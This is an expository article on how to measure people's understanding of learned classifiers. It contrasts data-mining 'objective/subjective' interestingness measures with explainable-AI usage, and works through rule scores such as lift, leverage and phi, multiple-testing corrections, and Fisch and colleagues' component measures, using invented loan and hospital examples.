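# Objective and subjective measures of how well people understand a learned classifier

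## What is measured, and two meanings of "objective" and "subjective"

A classifier is a function that assigns each case to one of several predefined classes. For example, it might label a loan applicant "will default" or "will repay", or an email "spam" or "not spam". To produce a learned classifier, a training algorithm adjusts the function to fit past cases whose classes are already recorded. The function picks up regularities in those cases, which people often want to know for their own sake. A bank would like to know which kinds of applicants default, as well as have a program that flags them.

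In the 1990s, researchers in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, began to measure how much those patterns are worth to the people who use them. Research on explainable AI, which develops ways of showing people how a model reaches its outputs, later took up the related problem of whether those people understand the model. Both fields divide their measures into "objective" and "subjective" ones, but they define the words differently, and a reader who doesn't notice this will misread results.

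An invented example illustrates the differences. A lender has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 300 default. Its classifier has two rules, which are IF-THEN statements that assign a class to the cases that meet their conditions. Rule 1 is "IF the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year THEN default." It covers (its condition is met by) 100 applicants, of whom 80 default. Rule 2 is "IF the loan exceeds half the applicant's yearly income THEN default." It covers 400 applicants, of whom 200 default. The default rate is therefore 30% overall, 80% under rule 1 and 50% under rule 2.

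### Reading knowledge out of a classifier

Some classifiers practically consist of rules. In a decision tree, for example, each path through a series of questions about a case to an answer is a rule. Other classifiers have to be translated into rules, such as the mixture classifier that Fisch, Gruhl and colleagues (2016) work with in *Towards Automation of Knowledge Understanding*. It adds together several probability distributions, called components. Each component belongs to one class and, for numerical attributes, has the shape of a hill over some region of the data. To classify a new case, the classifier adds up the weighted heights of each class's hills at the case's location and picks the class with the largest total.

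To turn a component into a rule, the analyst projects the hill onto each numerical attribute separately and labels the projection "low" or "high". For an attribute with categories, the analyst keeps only the categories whose probability exceeds a threshold. Joining these conditions with AND gives the IF part of the rule, and the component's class gives the THEN part. One rule that Fisch and colleagues extract this way reads, in effect: if the first attribute is low, the second is high and the third is A or B, then the class is blue. Projecting onto one attribute at a time loses any dependence between attributes, so Fisch and colleagues recommend training the classifier with hills that contain no such dependence. This limits what the classifier can model, and they would accept that limit only where the application calls for readable rules.

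Large neural networks seldom allow even this much, so people rely on explanations in a wider sense, meaning anything shown to a person to convey how a model reaches its outputs. These include rules, examples of similar cases, and feature scores, which put a number on each attribute's contribution to an output. They also include counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input, such as a smaller loan, that would have led to a different output. Many of these methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the approximation rarely captures the model's reasoning in full, and that two methods can give conflicting explanations. An explanation can fail because it misdescribes the model or because the reader does not understand it.

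### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier's output matches the true class. Calculating it requires only the outputs and the true classes, with no human participants. High accuracy does not guarantee that there is much to understand about the classifier. A program that answered "will repay" for all the lender's applicants would be right 700 times out of 1,000, but it would contain no information about who defaults.

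Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of knowledge a classifier contains. Fisch and colleagues compared their mixture classifier with a support vector machine (which looks directly for the best boundary between classes), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on data sets that included one of 178 wines. All four scored 97.2% on the wines held back for testing, or one error in 36. The decision tree produces rules that a person can read, whereas the nearest-neighbour method copies the class of the most similar stored wine and produces no general rules.

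Even classifiers of the same type can behave almost the same way but differ internally. Fisch and colleagues trained mixture models with 6, 8 and 12 components on an artificial data set and got almost identical decision boundaries, the lines that separate one class from another. If an analyst turned each component into a rule, one model would give six rules and another twelve. Because the models sort nearly every case alike, their outputs would not reveal which set of rules each one contained.

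### The split in data mining

By the mid-1990s, discovery programs were producing far more patterns than people wanted to read. The usual remedy was to score patterns by interestingness, the field's word for how much a pattern deserves a user's attention. While working on KEFIR, a system that looked for notable deviations in healthcare data, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus (1994) argued in *The Interestingness of Deviations* that a finding is as interesting as the estimated benefit of an action someone could take in response.

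Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, credit that work with observing that objective measures miss part of what matters, and they build on it by classifying measures as objective or subjective. An objective measure depends only on the structure of a pattern and the data behind it. For a rule "if A then B", it is typically a function of how often A occurs, how often B occurs and how often they occur together. A subjective measure also depends on the user who examines the pattern. In their example, a pattern that points to insider trading is of great interest to officials at the US Securities and Exchange Commission but of very little use to a homeless person in New York. They say a pattern may interest a particular user because it is unexpected, meaning that it contradicts what the user believes, or because it is actionable,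 meaning that the user can act on it to their advantage.

A subjective measure in this sense can still be precise. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin represent a user's beliefs as probabilities and compute how far a new pattern shifts them, so two analysts who start from the same beliefs and evidence get the same number.

A year later, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, gave the best-known definition in the field. They described knowledge discovery as a search for "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". A pattern, in their sense, can be a whole fitted model, such as a classifier. It is valid if it holds on new data with some degree of certainty, and novel if it is new at least to the system and preferably to the user. It is potentially useful if it leads to some benefit for the user or the task, and understandable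 if people can grasp it, when necessary after further processing.

Fayyad and colleagues thought that certainty and utility can often be measured, for instance as estimated accuracy on new data or as dollars saved. They called novelty and understandability "much more subjective", though they allowed that simplicity, such as the number of bits needed to describe a pattern, can sometimes stand in for understandability. This does not quite match the 1995 split, because money saved can be measured but still depends on whose money it is. Whether a quantity can be calculated is separate from whether it depends on the user, and the objective/subjective division in data mining concerns only the second.

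McGarry (2005), in *A survey of interestingness measures for knowledge discovery*, still used the two-way division and counted unexpectedness, actionability and novelty as subjective. He illustrates why both sides matter with a supermarket rule that people who buy nappies also buy baby food. The rule would be accurate, but nobody would be surprised by it or gain anything from it.

People have disagreed about where the boundary lies. Freitas objected to the common view that surprisingness is inherently subjective and proposed objective measures for it. For example, a rule that is an exception to a more general rule already found in the data may well surprise the user, and a program can find it without asking anyone. This method uses the general rule as a substitute for the user's expectation, so it works only if the user expected what the general rule implies.

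Fisch and colleagues applied the division to understanding a trained classifier. They define objective measures as those that assess the extracted knowledge without relating it to the user's prior knowledge or needs. They list novelty, usefulness, understandability, actionability and unexpectedness as subjective, and define seven objective measures for the components of a mixture classifier. They also suggest that the objective scores have some bearing on the subjective qualities. For example, a component that covers cases of only one class should give a rule that is easier to understand. This is plausible, but they support it by reasoning about the definitions, and their case studies use benchmark data sets. Whether such links hold for actual readers has to be tested empirically.

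### A third class for goals

Geng and Hamilton proposed a finer division in a 2006 survey, which University of Regina course notes restate. They sorted nine criteria of interestingness into three classes. Conciseness, generality, reliability, peculiarity and diversity are objective, novelty and surprisingness are subjective, and utility and actionability are "semantic".

Semantic measures form a separate class because the user supplies a different kind of input. For a subjective measure in the narrower sense, the user supplies knowledge or expectations about the data, often in the same form as the patterns themselves ("I expect half of these applicants to default"). For a semantic measure, the user supplies a goal, usually as a utility function that assigns values to outcomes. For example, a store manager may prefer rules about high-profit goods to rules with greater statistical significance,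 and this preference contains no belief about the data.

According to the same notes, some researchers treat semantic measures as a type of subjective measure, because the domain knowledge still comes from the user. *Semantics-Based Classification of Rule Interestingness Measures* also classes both the user's goals and the user's beliefs as subjective. This wider use of "subjective" is more convenient for classifiers, since both kinds of score change when the user changes. Rule 1 shows this for goals. The lender can act on missed payments by charging more or declining the loan, but an applicant with the same information and beliefs cannot undo last year's missed payments. Geng and Hamilton's distinction is still useful, because a system that records what users believe does not necessarily record what they want.

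### The second meaning, in explanation research

Researchers in explainable AI use "objective" and "subjective" differently. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviews 97 user studies and separates objective from subjective understanding. Objective understanding is performance on a task that tests a person's understanding, most prominently forward simulation, where the participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. Subjective understanding is what people report in a questionnaire, such as whether they agree with "I understand this decision algorithm". Both kinds require a human participant, so neither is objective in the data miners' sense. Tested understanding and self-reported understanding are clearer names.

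Rong and colleagues warn that tested and self-reported understanding often disagree, but few studies allow a comparison. They list 25 studies that tested understanding and 22 that asked for self-reports, and only nine are in both groups.

Recent papers still use the terms this way. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment about a credit-scoring model, the "objective assessment" included asking which single feature an applicant could change to reach a given score. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the explanation was easy to understand and detailed enough, and these ratings were the "subjective measures". In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of fairness metrics for a job-matching system. Their objective measure was a nine-question test, including six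 questions with written answers that researchers marked against a rubric. Their subjective measure was a four-question rating scale. The ratings tracked participants' prior familiarity with the subject, not their test scores. "Objective" here evidently means that someone other than the participant decides whether an answer is right, even if that decision involves judgement.

Explanation researchers also use scores that involve no participants, which they call functional evaluation. These scores most commonly measure fidelity, or correctness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Baer and colleagues combined such a score with a test and a set of ratings in one experiment. Their 200 participants saw time-series charts with a highlighted stretch that supposedly marked what a simulated AI had based its classification on. Because the researchers had built the AI,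 they could set correctness exactly by making the highlight overlap the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants completed 20 practice trials with feedback, predicted the AI's classification in 20 more trials without feedback, and then filled in ratings. The number of correct predictions is a property of the participant, while the percentage of overlap is a property of the highlighting and was fixed before anyone took part.

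Put together, the two vocabularies cover four different things:

| What someone computes or collects | What it describes | Example with rule 1 | Usual names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score with no user | The rule, classifier or explanation | 80 of the 100 covered applicants default | Objective measure (data mining); functional evaluation (explainable AI) |
| A score relative to a model of the user's beliefs or goals | The relation between the finding and a recorded belief or goal | How far the 80% default rate lies from the rate a loan officer expected | Subjective measure; for goals, sometimes semantic measure |
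| A test of a person | What the person can do | How often the officer correctly predicts the classifier's output for new applicants | Objective understanding |
| A person's own rating | What the person reports | The officer's agreement, from 1 to 7, with "I understand this rule" | Subjective understanding |

A score calculated without reference to a user describes the knowledge, not the person. Rule 1 is correct for 80 of its 100 applicants whether or not anyone at the bank understands it. Adding a model of a loan officer's beliefs makes the score reflect the officer more closely, but only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the bank recorded those beliefs three years ago, the calculation will be exact, but the officer's beliefs may have changed since then.

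Tests measure the actual person's understanding, but each test covers only a particular ability. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's classifications accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to read too much into. An officer might think rule 1 catches 80% of all defaulters, when it catches 80 of 300, or about 27%, and could still sincerely rate their understanding a 7.

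## Scoring a single rule from counts

The most common objective measures of a rule use only three numbers. For a rule "IF A THEN C", P(A) is the share of cases that meet condition A, P(C) is the share that belong to class C, and P(A,C) is the share that do both. For the lender's rule 1 (missed payments), these are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.08, and for rule 2 (large loans), they are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Measure | Formula | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
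|---|---|---|---|
| Support | P(A,C) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Confidence | P(A,C) / P(A) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lift | P(A,C) / (P(A) × P(C)) | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Leverage (Piatetsky-Shapiro's measure) | P(A,C) − P(A) × P(C) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Phi coefficient | Leverage / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(C) × (1 − P(C))) | 0.364 | 0.356 |

Support is high when the rule is right about a large share of all cases, and confidence is high when the rule is usually right about the cases it covers. Neither accounts for how common the class is overall, so confidence can be very misleading. In an example from the textbook chapter *Association Analysis*, 20% of people drink tea, 80% drink coffee and 15% drink both. The rule "IF tea THEN coffee" has a confidence of 0.75, but tea drinkers are less likely than other people to drink coffee. The rule's lift is 0.94, and any lift below 1 means that the class is less likely when the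 condition holds. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) report in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* that when a program searched the standard benchmark data set Covtype by minimum support and confidence, the top 197,183,686 rules all had a lift below 1.

Lift and leverage both compare the rule with what we would expect if A and C were independent, meaning that the condition had no bearing on the class. In that case, 30% of the 100 applicants with missed payments, or 30 people, would default, but 80 actually do. Lift is the ratio of the two numbers (80/30 = 2.67), and leverage is the difference, 50 extra defaulters, as a share of all 1,000 applicants. Rule 2 covers 200 defaulters where independence would give 120, so its lift is lower but its leverage is higher, with 80 extra defaulters.

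Lift can therefore be high for a rule that covers very few people. A rule that covered five applicants, four of whom defaulted, would have the same confidence and lift as rule 1, but a leverage of only 0.0025. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no variables. It equals leverage divided by a factor that puts it on a scale from −1 to +1, and it is nearly the same for the lender's two rules.

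Rule 1 has higher confidence and lift, rule 2 has higher support and leverage, and their phi values are nearly equal. All five scores are objective, but the counts alone don't determine which rule is better. A lender that wants to decline few applicants and be right about them has reason to use lift. Leverage is the better guide for a lender that wants to find many future defaulters and can tolerate more false alarms.

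Measures can disagree much more than this. *Association Analysis* ranks ten tables of counts by nine measures, and one table comes first on lift and last on phi. In that table, the second item occurs in only 65 of 10,000 records, and 61 of those also contain the first item. The lift is 3.7, but phi is only 0.13 because the first item also occurs in 2,483 records without the second.

Those textbook tables were chosen to highlight the differences between measures, though. Tan and Kumar (2000), in *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns*, found that leverage, confidence and several other measures behave much like the correlation coefficient at the levels of support typical in practice. The choice of measure matters most for rules about very rare or very common things.

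### Choosing a measure by its properties

One way to choose is to decide first how a good score ought to behave. In 1991 Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed three principles:

1. The score is zero if A and C are independent.
2. The score rises as P(A,C) rises, if P(A) and P(C) stay the same.
3. The score falls as P(A) or P(C) rises, if the other two quantities stay the same.

Freitas notes in *On Rule Interestingness Measures* that leverage is the simplest measure that satisfies all three. Confidence violates the first because under independence it equals P(C), which is 0.30 for the lender, instead of 0. Lift also violates it, because it equals 1 under independence, but subtracting 1 fixes that. Major and Mangano later added a fourth principle, that if two rules have the same confidence and it is above the base rate of the class, the rule that covers more cases should score higher. Lift fails this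 test, and subtracting a constant doesn't help, because lift is confidence divided by P(C), so the two rules get the same score however many cases each covers.

Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2002) approached the problem differently. They asked what happens to a score when someone rearranges the table of four counts behind a rule: cases with both A and C, with A only, with C only, and with neither. The University of Regina notes list five properties from their work, which the lender's rules can illustrate:

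- **Symmetry.** "IF A THEN C" gets the same score as "IF C THEN A". This holds for lift, leverage and phi. It doesn't hold for confidence: 80% of applicants with missed payments default, but only 27% of defaulters had missed payments.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying a row or column of the table by a constant leaves the score unchanged. If the lender's data contained twice as many defaulters, with the same habits, rule 1's confidence would rise to 0.89 and its lift would fall to 1.93. The odds ratio would stay at 12.4. It divides the odds of default among covered applicants (80 to 20) by the odds among the rest (220 to 680).
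- **Sign reversal.** Reversing the conclusion reverses the sign. The leverage of "IF missed payments THEN repay" is −0.05.
- **Inversion.** Replacing both A and C with their opposites leaves the score unchanged. "IF fewer than two missed payments THEN repay" has the same phi as rule 1, 0.364, but its lift is only 1.08.
- **Null addition.** Adding cases with neither A nor C leaves the score unchanged. This is true of the cosine measure, P(A,C) / √(P(A) × P(C)), but not of lift, leverage or phi.

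The last property matters in practice. Suppose the lender adds records from a branch where 1,000 people applied for small loans, none had missed payments and none defaulted. Phi rises to 0.418 for rule 1 and 0.490 for rule 2, so two rules that had nearly tied are now clearly separated, even though each covers the same applicants as before. The cosine scores stay at 0.46 and 0.58.

No useful measure can have every property on the list. If a score doesn't depend on the number of cases with neither A nor C, and also stays the same under inversion, then it can't depend on the number of cases with both, because inversion swaps the two counts. Such a score couldn't reflect how often the rule is right.

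An analyst therefore has to choose a measure that suits the purpose of the analysis. *Association Analysis* recommends the odds ratio for medical studies, where the ratio of sick to healthy participants depends on how researchers recruited them. For finding related words in documents, it recommends measures that null addition doesn't affect, since adding articles about ice fishing shouldn't change how closely "data" and "mining" are related. For answers to true/false questions, where both answers carry equal weight, it recommends measures that inversion doesn't affect.

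Even symmetry is disputed. Tan and colleagues include it in their list, but Freitas considers it a defect in a measure for classification rules, because such a rule is meant to predict the class from the attributes, not the reverse. Tan and colleagues compared 21 existing measures and concluded that each suits some applications and not others. Freitas likewise holds that no measure is best for all domains. The calculation is objective once someone has chosen the formula, but the choice depends on what they want from the rules.

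### Whether the rule holds for new cases

All these scores describe the cases in the data, but the lender wants to know about next year's applicants. The basic check is to find the rules using only some of the cases, then recompute the scores on the rest.

This check matters because a search program tries so many rules. If 30% of all applicants default, five applicants picked at random will all default about 0.24% of the time. A program that tries 10,000 irrelevant conditions, each met by five applicants, will therefore find about 24 rules with a confidence of 1.00 on average. Real searches can be much larger, since 20 yes/no attributes allow about 3.5 billion conditions when a rule can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, simulated shopping data in which no products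 were associated, and found that lift was poor at filtering out the resulting noise.

Statisticians handle this with a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if A and C were independent. Fisher's exact test calculates it from the four counts. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, but that threshold was designed for a single test. Hämäläinen and Webb note that if a program tests 100,000 spurious patterns at 0.05, on average about 5,000 will pass.

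The stricter of the two standards for handling many tests at once limits the familywise error rate, the probability of accepting even one false rule. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 100,000 tests a rule needs a p-value of at most 0.0000005. According to *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025), this makes a search nearly useless because it rejects most of the genuine rules too. The Westfall-Young method does better. It generates many artificial data sets that contain no real associations, records the smallest p-value in each, and sets the threshold so that only a small fraction of these data sets would yield any discovery.

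The looser standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false rules among the accepted ones. The usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It accepts every rule up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Suppose five rules have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.2. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first four rules, whereas the Bonferroni correction would accept only the first.

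Hämäläinen and Webb suggest controlling the familywise error rate where a false discovery is intolerable, such as when accepting a new medical treatment, and the false discovery rate for exploration. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) argues for controlling the false discovery rate in a newer kind of search, which uses one generative model to find behaviours of another.

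Holding data back also reduces the number of tests. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes a method, proposed by Webb, that searches one part of the data and tests only the promising rules on the other part. The Bonferroni correction then counts only those rules, typically orders of magnitude fewer than the rules considered in the full search. But each rule covers only about half as many cases in each part, so some true rules no longer reach significance.

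These methods work well for what they are designed to do, but a rule can pass them and still be something that everybody knew. Liu and Kashima (2026), in *DiSARM*, mined 3.3 million grocery orders and took the ten best rules by lift, by leverage and by the J-measure, which expresses in bits how much the condition tells one about the conclusion. Every rule held up on the held-back orders. A language model then rated how surprising each rule was, from 1 to 5, and all of them got a 1. (Human ratings of 170 rules from the project correlated at 0.72 with the model's, so the scores are a reasonable guide but not a substitute for asking people.)

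Liu and Kashima also showed a language model a sample of the orders and asked it for rules that were statistically significant but not obvious. Its rules averaged 3.4 for surprise, but only 44% held up, and only 2% did on a smaller grocery data set.

### Estimating surprise from the data alone

Freitas proposed looking for surprising rules without asking users what they expect. In *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken define three measures that do this.

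Suppose the lender's applicants fall into four groups of 250, by age (under 30 or older) and by length of loan (short or long). The default rate is 56% among young applicants with long loans and among older applicants with short loans, and 4% in the other two groups, which still makes 300 defaulters. Rule 3 is "IF the applicant is under 30 AND the loan is long THEN default." Neither condition alone helps predict default, since the default rate is 30% among young applicants, older applicants, short loans and long loans alike.

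**Attribute surprisingness** detects this situation using information gain, the number of bits by which knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average information gain of the rule's attributes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes. Freitas reasons that people who know a field already know its best individual predictors, so a rule built from attributes that look irrelevant one at a time is more likely to surprise them. Both attributes in rule 3 have an information gain of zero, so the rule scores 1, the maximum.

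But an attribute can also have low information gain for uninteresting reasons, such as applying to few cases. Rules 1 and 2 both score about 0.91, not far below rule 3. Attribute surprisingness also came last of the 11 measures that Carvalho and colleagues compared with users' ratings.

**Counting minimum generalisations** (MinGen) removes a rule's conditions one at a time and checks whether each shortened rule predicts a different class. The score is the fraction of removals that change the prediction. Removing either condition from rule 3 leaves a rule that covers mostly applicants who repay, so both shortened rules predict "repay" and the score is 2/2 = 1. Someone who knew only the general pattern would be wrong about the applicants rule 3 covers. However, rule 1 also scores 1, because removing its only condition leaves all the applicants, most of whom repay. Any one-condition rule that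 predicts the less common of two classes scores 1 for the same reason, whether or not it would surprise anyone.

**Information change** takes account of how far the probabilities shift, as well as whether the prediction flips. Hussain and colleagues devised it for a rule with two conditions that contradicts a more general, "common sense" rule. The score is the difference between the number of bits needed to describe the class using the specific rule's own probabilities and the total needed using the probabilities from the two one-condition rules. Rule 3's own probabilities need 0.99 bits. The one-condition rules both put the default rate at 30% and need 1.20 bits each, for a total of 2.40, so the score is 1.41. Because the formula adds the two one-condition figures, the score would be above zero even if all three default rates agreed, so it is better for ranking exceptions than for deciding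 whether a rule is an exception.

Carvalho and colleagues adapted the measure to decision trees, where removing the last condition on the path gives the general rule. If this shorter rule predicts the same class, there is no exception and the rule gets no score. For this reason, only two to five of the nine rules they showed each user had a score.

### The pregnancy rule

Carvalho and colleagues open with a classic example of an uninteresting rule, "IF the patient is pregnant THEN the patient is female." The rule is accurate and easy to read, but readers learn nothing from it.

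In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 520 are women and 40 are pregnant. The rule "if pregnant, then female" has a confidence of 1.00 and a lift of 1.92, the highest possible for any rule that predicts "female" in this hospital. Its leverage (0.019) and phi (0.20) are modest only because few patients are pregnant, and they would also be modest for an important discovery about 40 patients. Testing on held-out data would not rule it out, because it would be right there too. Correcting for multiple testing would not either, because the probability that 40 patients picked at random would all be women is less than one in 200 billion.

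The estimates of surprise don't reliably detect it either. Knowing whether a patient is pregnant removes only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about sex, because most patients are not pregnant and half of those are men. Attribute surprisingness is therefore 0.96, higher than for either of the lender's original rules. MinGen correctly gives a score of 0, but only because removing the condition leaves all the patients, most of whom happen to be women. In a hospital with slightly more men than women, the same rule would score 1. Information change is undefined here, but in the hospital with more men, the rule would count as an exception worth reporting by that measure.

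A program can at least use the rule to remove others. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a redundancy test that detects when adding an item to a pattern doesn't reduce the number of cases. "Pregnant and female" covers exactly the same patients as "pregnant", so once the program has reported that pregnancy is associated with oedema (swelling), it can drop the pattern "pregnant, female and oedema". The test keeps the link between pregnancy and being female because nothing else in the data implies it. That link should be discarded because every reader already knows it, but the hospital's data doesn't record what readers know.

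## Scoring the components of a trained classifier

The scores for single rules require that a case either meets a rule's condition or doesn't. In the mixture classifier that Fisch and colleagues work with, every rule applies to every case to some degree, so an analyst can't count the cases a rule covers. Their seven objective measures use probabilities instead of counts, and most depend on the classifier's other rules as well as the data.

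### How a component becomes a rule

The classifier is generative, meaning that it models how the cases of each class are distributed, so a program can produce artificial cases from it. A discriminative classifier, such as a support vector machine, models only the boundary between classes. Fisch and colleagues split the training cases by class and fit a separate mixture to each class. Their training method, variational Bayesian inference, starts with too many components and drops those that end up with almost no weight. The weights of the remaining components, called mixing coefficients, add up to 1. To find the probability that a case belongs to a class, the classifier adds up the weighted heights of that class's components at the case's location and divides the sum by the total for all classes. Readable rules are of little use if the classifier is inaccurate. This one was the best or joint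 best of the four they compared on 11 of the 19 data sets for which they report accuracy.

For numerical attributes, a component is a normal distribution with a centre and a covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of the matrix give the spread along each attribute, and the other entries give how pairs of attributes vary together. If those other entries are all zero, the matrix is diagonal, and the component's height is a product of bell curves, one per attribute. Each curve can then serve as a separate condition without losing information.

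Suppose one of the lender's "default" components is centred on an income of $30,000 and a loan of $20,000, with standard deviations of $5,000 and $4,000. Its rule is "IF income is low AND the loan is large THEN default", where "low" means the bell curve around $30,000. An applicant who earns $35,000 and borrows $20,000 matches the rule at 61% of its peak, and one who earns $40,000 and borrows the same amount matches it at 14%.

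Rules of this kind are less self-contained than the lender's rule 1. The classifier adds up the contributions of all its components, so a reader can't work out the output from a single rule. An applicant who fits one rule fairly well may still end up in another class.

*In Your Interest* (Fisch, Kalkowski and colleagues, 2011), which reports an earlier version of the work, gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier more readable. On 150 iris flowers of three species, unrestricted classifiers had seven to ten components and an average test error of 1.9%. The error was 3.8% with only three components, and 4.5% with three components and diagonal matrices. The simplest version therefore misclassified roughly seven flowers instead of three, and most of the increase came from using fewer components. The comparison is rough because the error in the two simpler versions varied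 by more than three percentage points between test rounds.

### The seven measures

The table applies the measures to a case simple enough to work out by hand. The model has one attribute and two equally weighted components, a "repay" hill with a mean of 0 and a "default" hill with a mean of 2. Both hills have a standard deviation of 1, and the data follow the model exactly.

| Measure | What the analyst computes | Score of either hill |
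|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Hellinger distance to the nearest other component | 0.63 |
| Distinguishability | 1 minus the height at which two components' curves cross, for the worst attribute and worst pair | 0.39 |
| Uniqueness | Share of the component's cases that belong to its class | 0.78 |
| Importance | Mixing coefficient, rescaled so that an average component gets 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination | Error without the component − error with it | 0.34 |
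| Representativity | Mismatch with the data without the component − mismatch with it | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | Entropy of the estimates of the component's parameters | Depends on the number of training cases |

The calculation of informativeness starts with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions p and q as the integral of √(p(x) × q(x)). It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For the two hills it is exp(−2²/8) = 0.61, and the Hellinger distance is √(1 − 0.61) = 0.63. Fisch and colleagues call a component very informative if it seems to describe a distinct process behind the data, and they treat its distance from the other components as the sign of this.

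Fisch and colleagues intend distinguishability to reflect whether a person could easily tell two rules apart. The analyst projects both components onto one attribute, scales both curves to a peak of 1, and finds the height at which the curves cross between their centres. The score is 1 minus that height, or 1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²)), where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The two hills cross at a height of 0.61, so their score is 0.39. Fisch and colleagues suggest that values above 0.1 could count as desirable. In 2011 they suggested 0.3, and neither figure comes from a test with readers.

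With one attribute and equal spreads, distinguishability is the square of the Hellinger distance. With more attributes the two measures can differ a lot, because separation on any attribute raises the Hellinger distance, while distinguishability depends only on the attribute with the least separation. If the two hills had a second attribute with identical curves, informativeness would stay at 0.63 but distinguishability would fall to 0.

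Distinguishability is a doubtful guide to which rules readers can tell apart. Two rules in Fisch and colleagues' own example are, in effect, "IF the first attribute is high AND the second is high AND the third is C THEN green" and "IF the first is high AND the second is low THEN blue." Few readers would confuse them, but their distinguishability is practically zero because they share the curve "high" for the first attribute. Fisch and colleagues also recommend using few different terms for each attribute, but rules that do this by sharing terms score badly on distinguishability.

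Uniqueness is rule confidence adapted to rules that apply by degrees. Each case counts in proportion to the component's responsibility for it, which is the component's share of the total weighted height at that point. If a "default" component has responsibilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for two defaulters and 0.5 for one applicant who repays, its uniqueness is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75.

Importance scores range from 0 to 1 and rank components in the same order as their weights. In a classifier with eight components, the average weight is 0.125, so a component with a weight of 0.05 scores 0.2 and one with a weight of 0.30 scores 0.6.

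To compute discrimination, the analyst deletes the component, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 and classifies the cases again. The two-hill classifier misclassifies 15.9% of cases. If either hill is deleted, it puts every case into the remaining class and misclassifies 50%, so each hill scores 0.34, the increase in the error rate. Fisch and colleagues allow other measures in place of the error rate, for example in medicine, where a missed disease can be much worse than a false alarm.

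To measure representativity, the analyst also deletes the component, but then checks how well the classifier's overall distribution fits the data. The analyst represents the data as a smoothed density, with a small bell curve on every case. A symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, measures the mismatch. The score covers only numerical attributes. It also depends on the width the analyst chooses for the bell curves, so two analysts can get different scores from the same classifier.

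Uncertainty relies on the Bayesian training method, which gives a probability distribution for each component's centre and spread instead of a single estimate. The entropy of these distributions is low if the data leave little doubt about the values. Entropy has no fixed range and can be negative. It also depends on the units. For example, recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars adds about 6.9 to the entropy of the estimated mean income. Comparisons therefore make sense only between components of the same classifier.

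### Eight components of a speech classifier

Fisch and colleagues demonstrate the measures on phoneme, a data set of 5,404 speech sounds in two classes. They compressed its five attributes to two and trained a classifier with diagonal covariance matrices, which ended up with eight components. They report four of the seven scores in full:

| Component | Informativeness | Uniqueness | Distinguishability | Discrimination |
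|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.782 | 0.013 | 0.1156 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.907 | 0.004 | 0.0194 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.390 | 0.002 | −0.0028 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.948 | 0.050 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | 0.740 | 0.999 | 0.257 | 0.0000 |
| 6 | 0.134 | 0.629 | 0.002 | 0.0722 |
| 7 | 0.513 | 0.452 | 0.058 | 0.0157 |
| 8 | 0.522 | 0.208 | 0.013 | 0.0028 |

Component 5 has the highest informativeness, uniqueness and distinguishability. It is well separated from the others, and almost all its cases belong to one class. Yet its discrimination is 0, because component 2 dominates that region and the classifier gives the same answers without component 5. Someone who only wants correct outputs could therefore delete component 5, but ranking components by discrimination would be a mistake for anyone trying to learn what groups the data contain, because they would miss a clear one.

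A discrimination of 0 doesn't always mean that a component is dispensable, though. Suppose training had split the "repay" hill in the two-hill example into two identical halves, each with half the weight. Deleting one half would raise the error by only 1.4 percentage points, but deleting both would raise it by 34. Tian (2026) notes in *Beyond receptive fields* that redundancy can also make removing a single unit from a neural network uninformative. Tian's experiments show that removal can also overstate a part's contribution. On simulated genomes, cutting certain blocks out of a trained network hurt performance 8.3 times as much as training a network without them, because the cut also severed a path that carried information from the rest of the sequence. Retraining without the component is a slower but safer test.

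Component 3 has a negative discrimination because removing it lowers the classifier's error on test data from 21.46% to 21.18%. The score comes from this comparison, so the lower error is not independent evidence for it. The figures are consistent with a test set of 1,081 sounds, a fifth of the data, which would mean the classifier gets three more sounds right without the component. Only new data could show whether removing it really helps.

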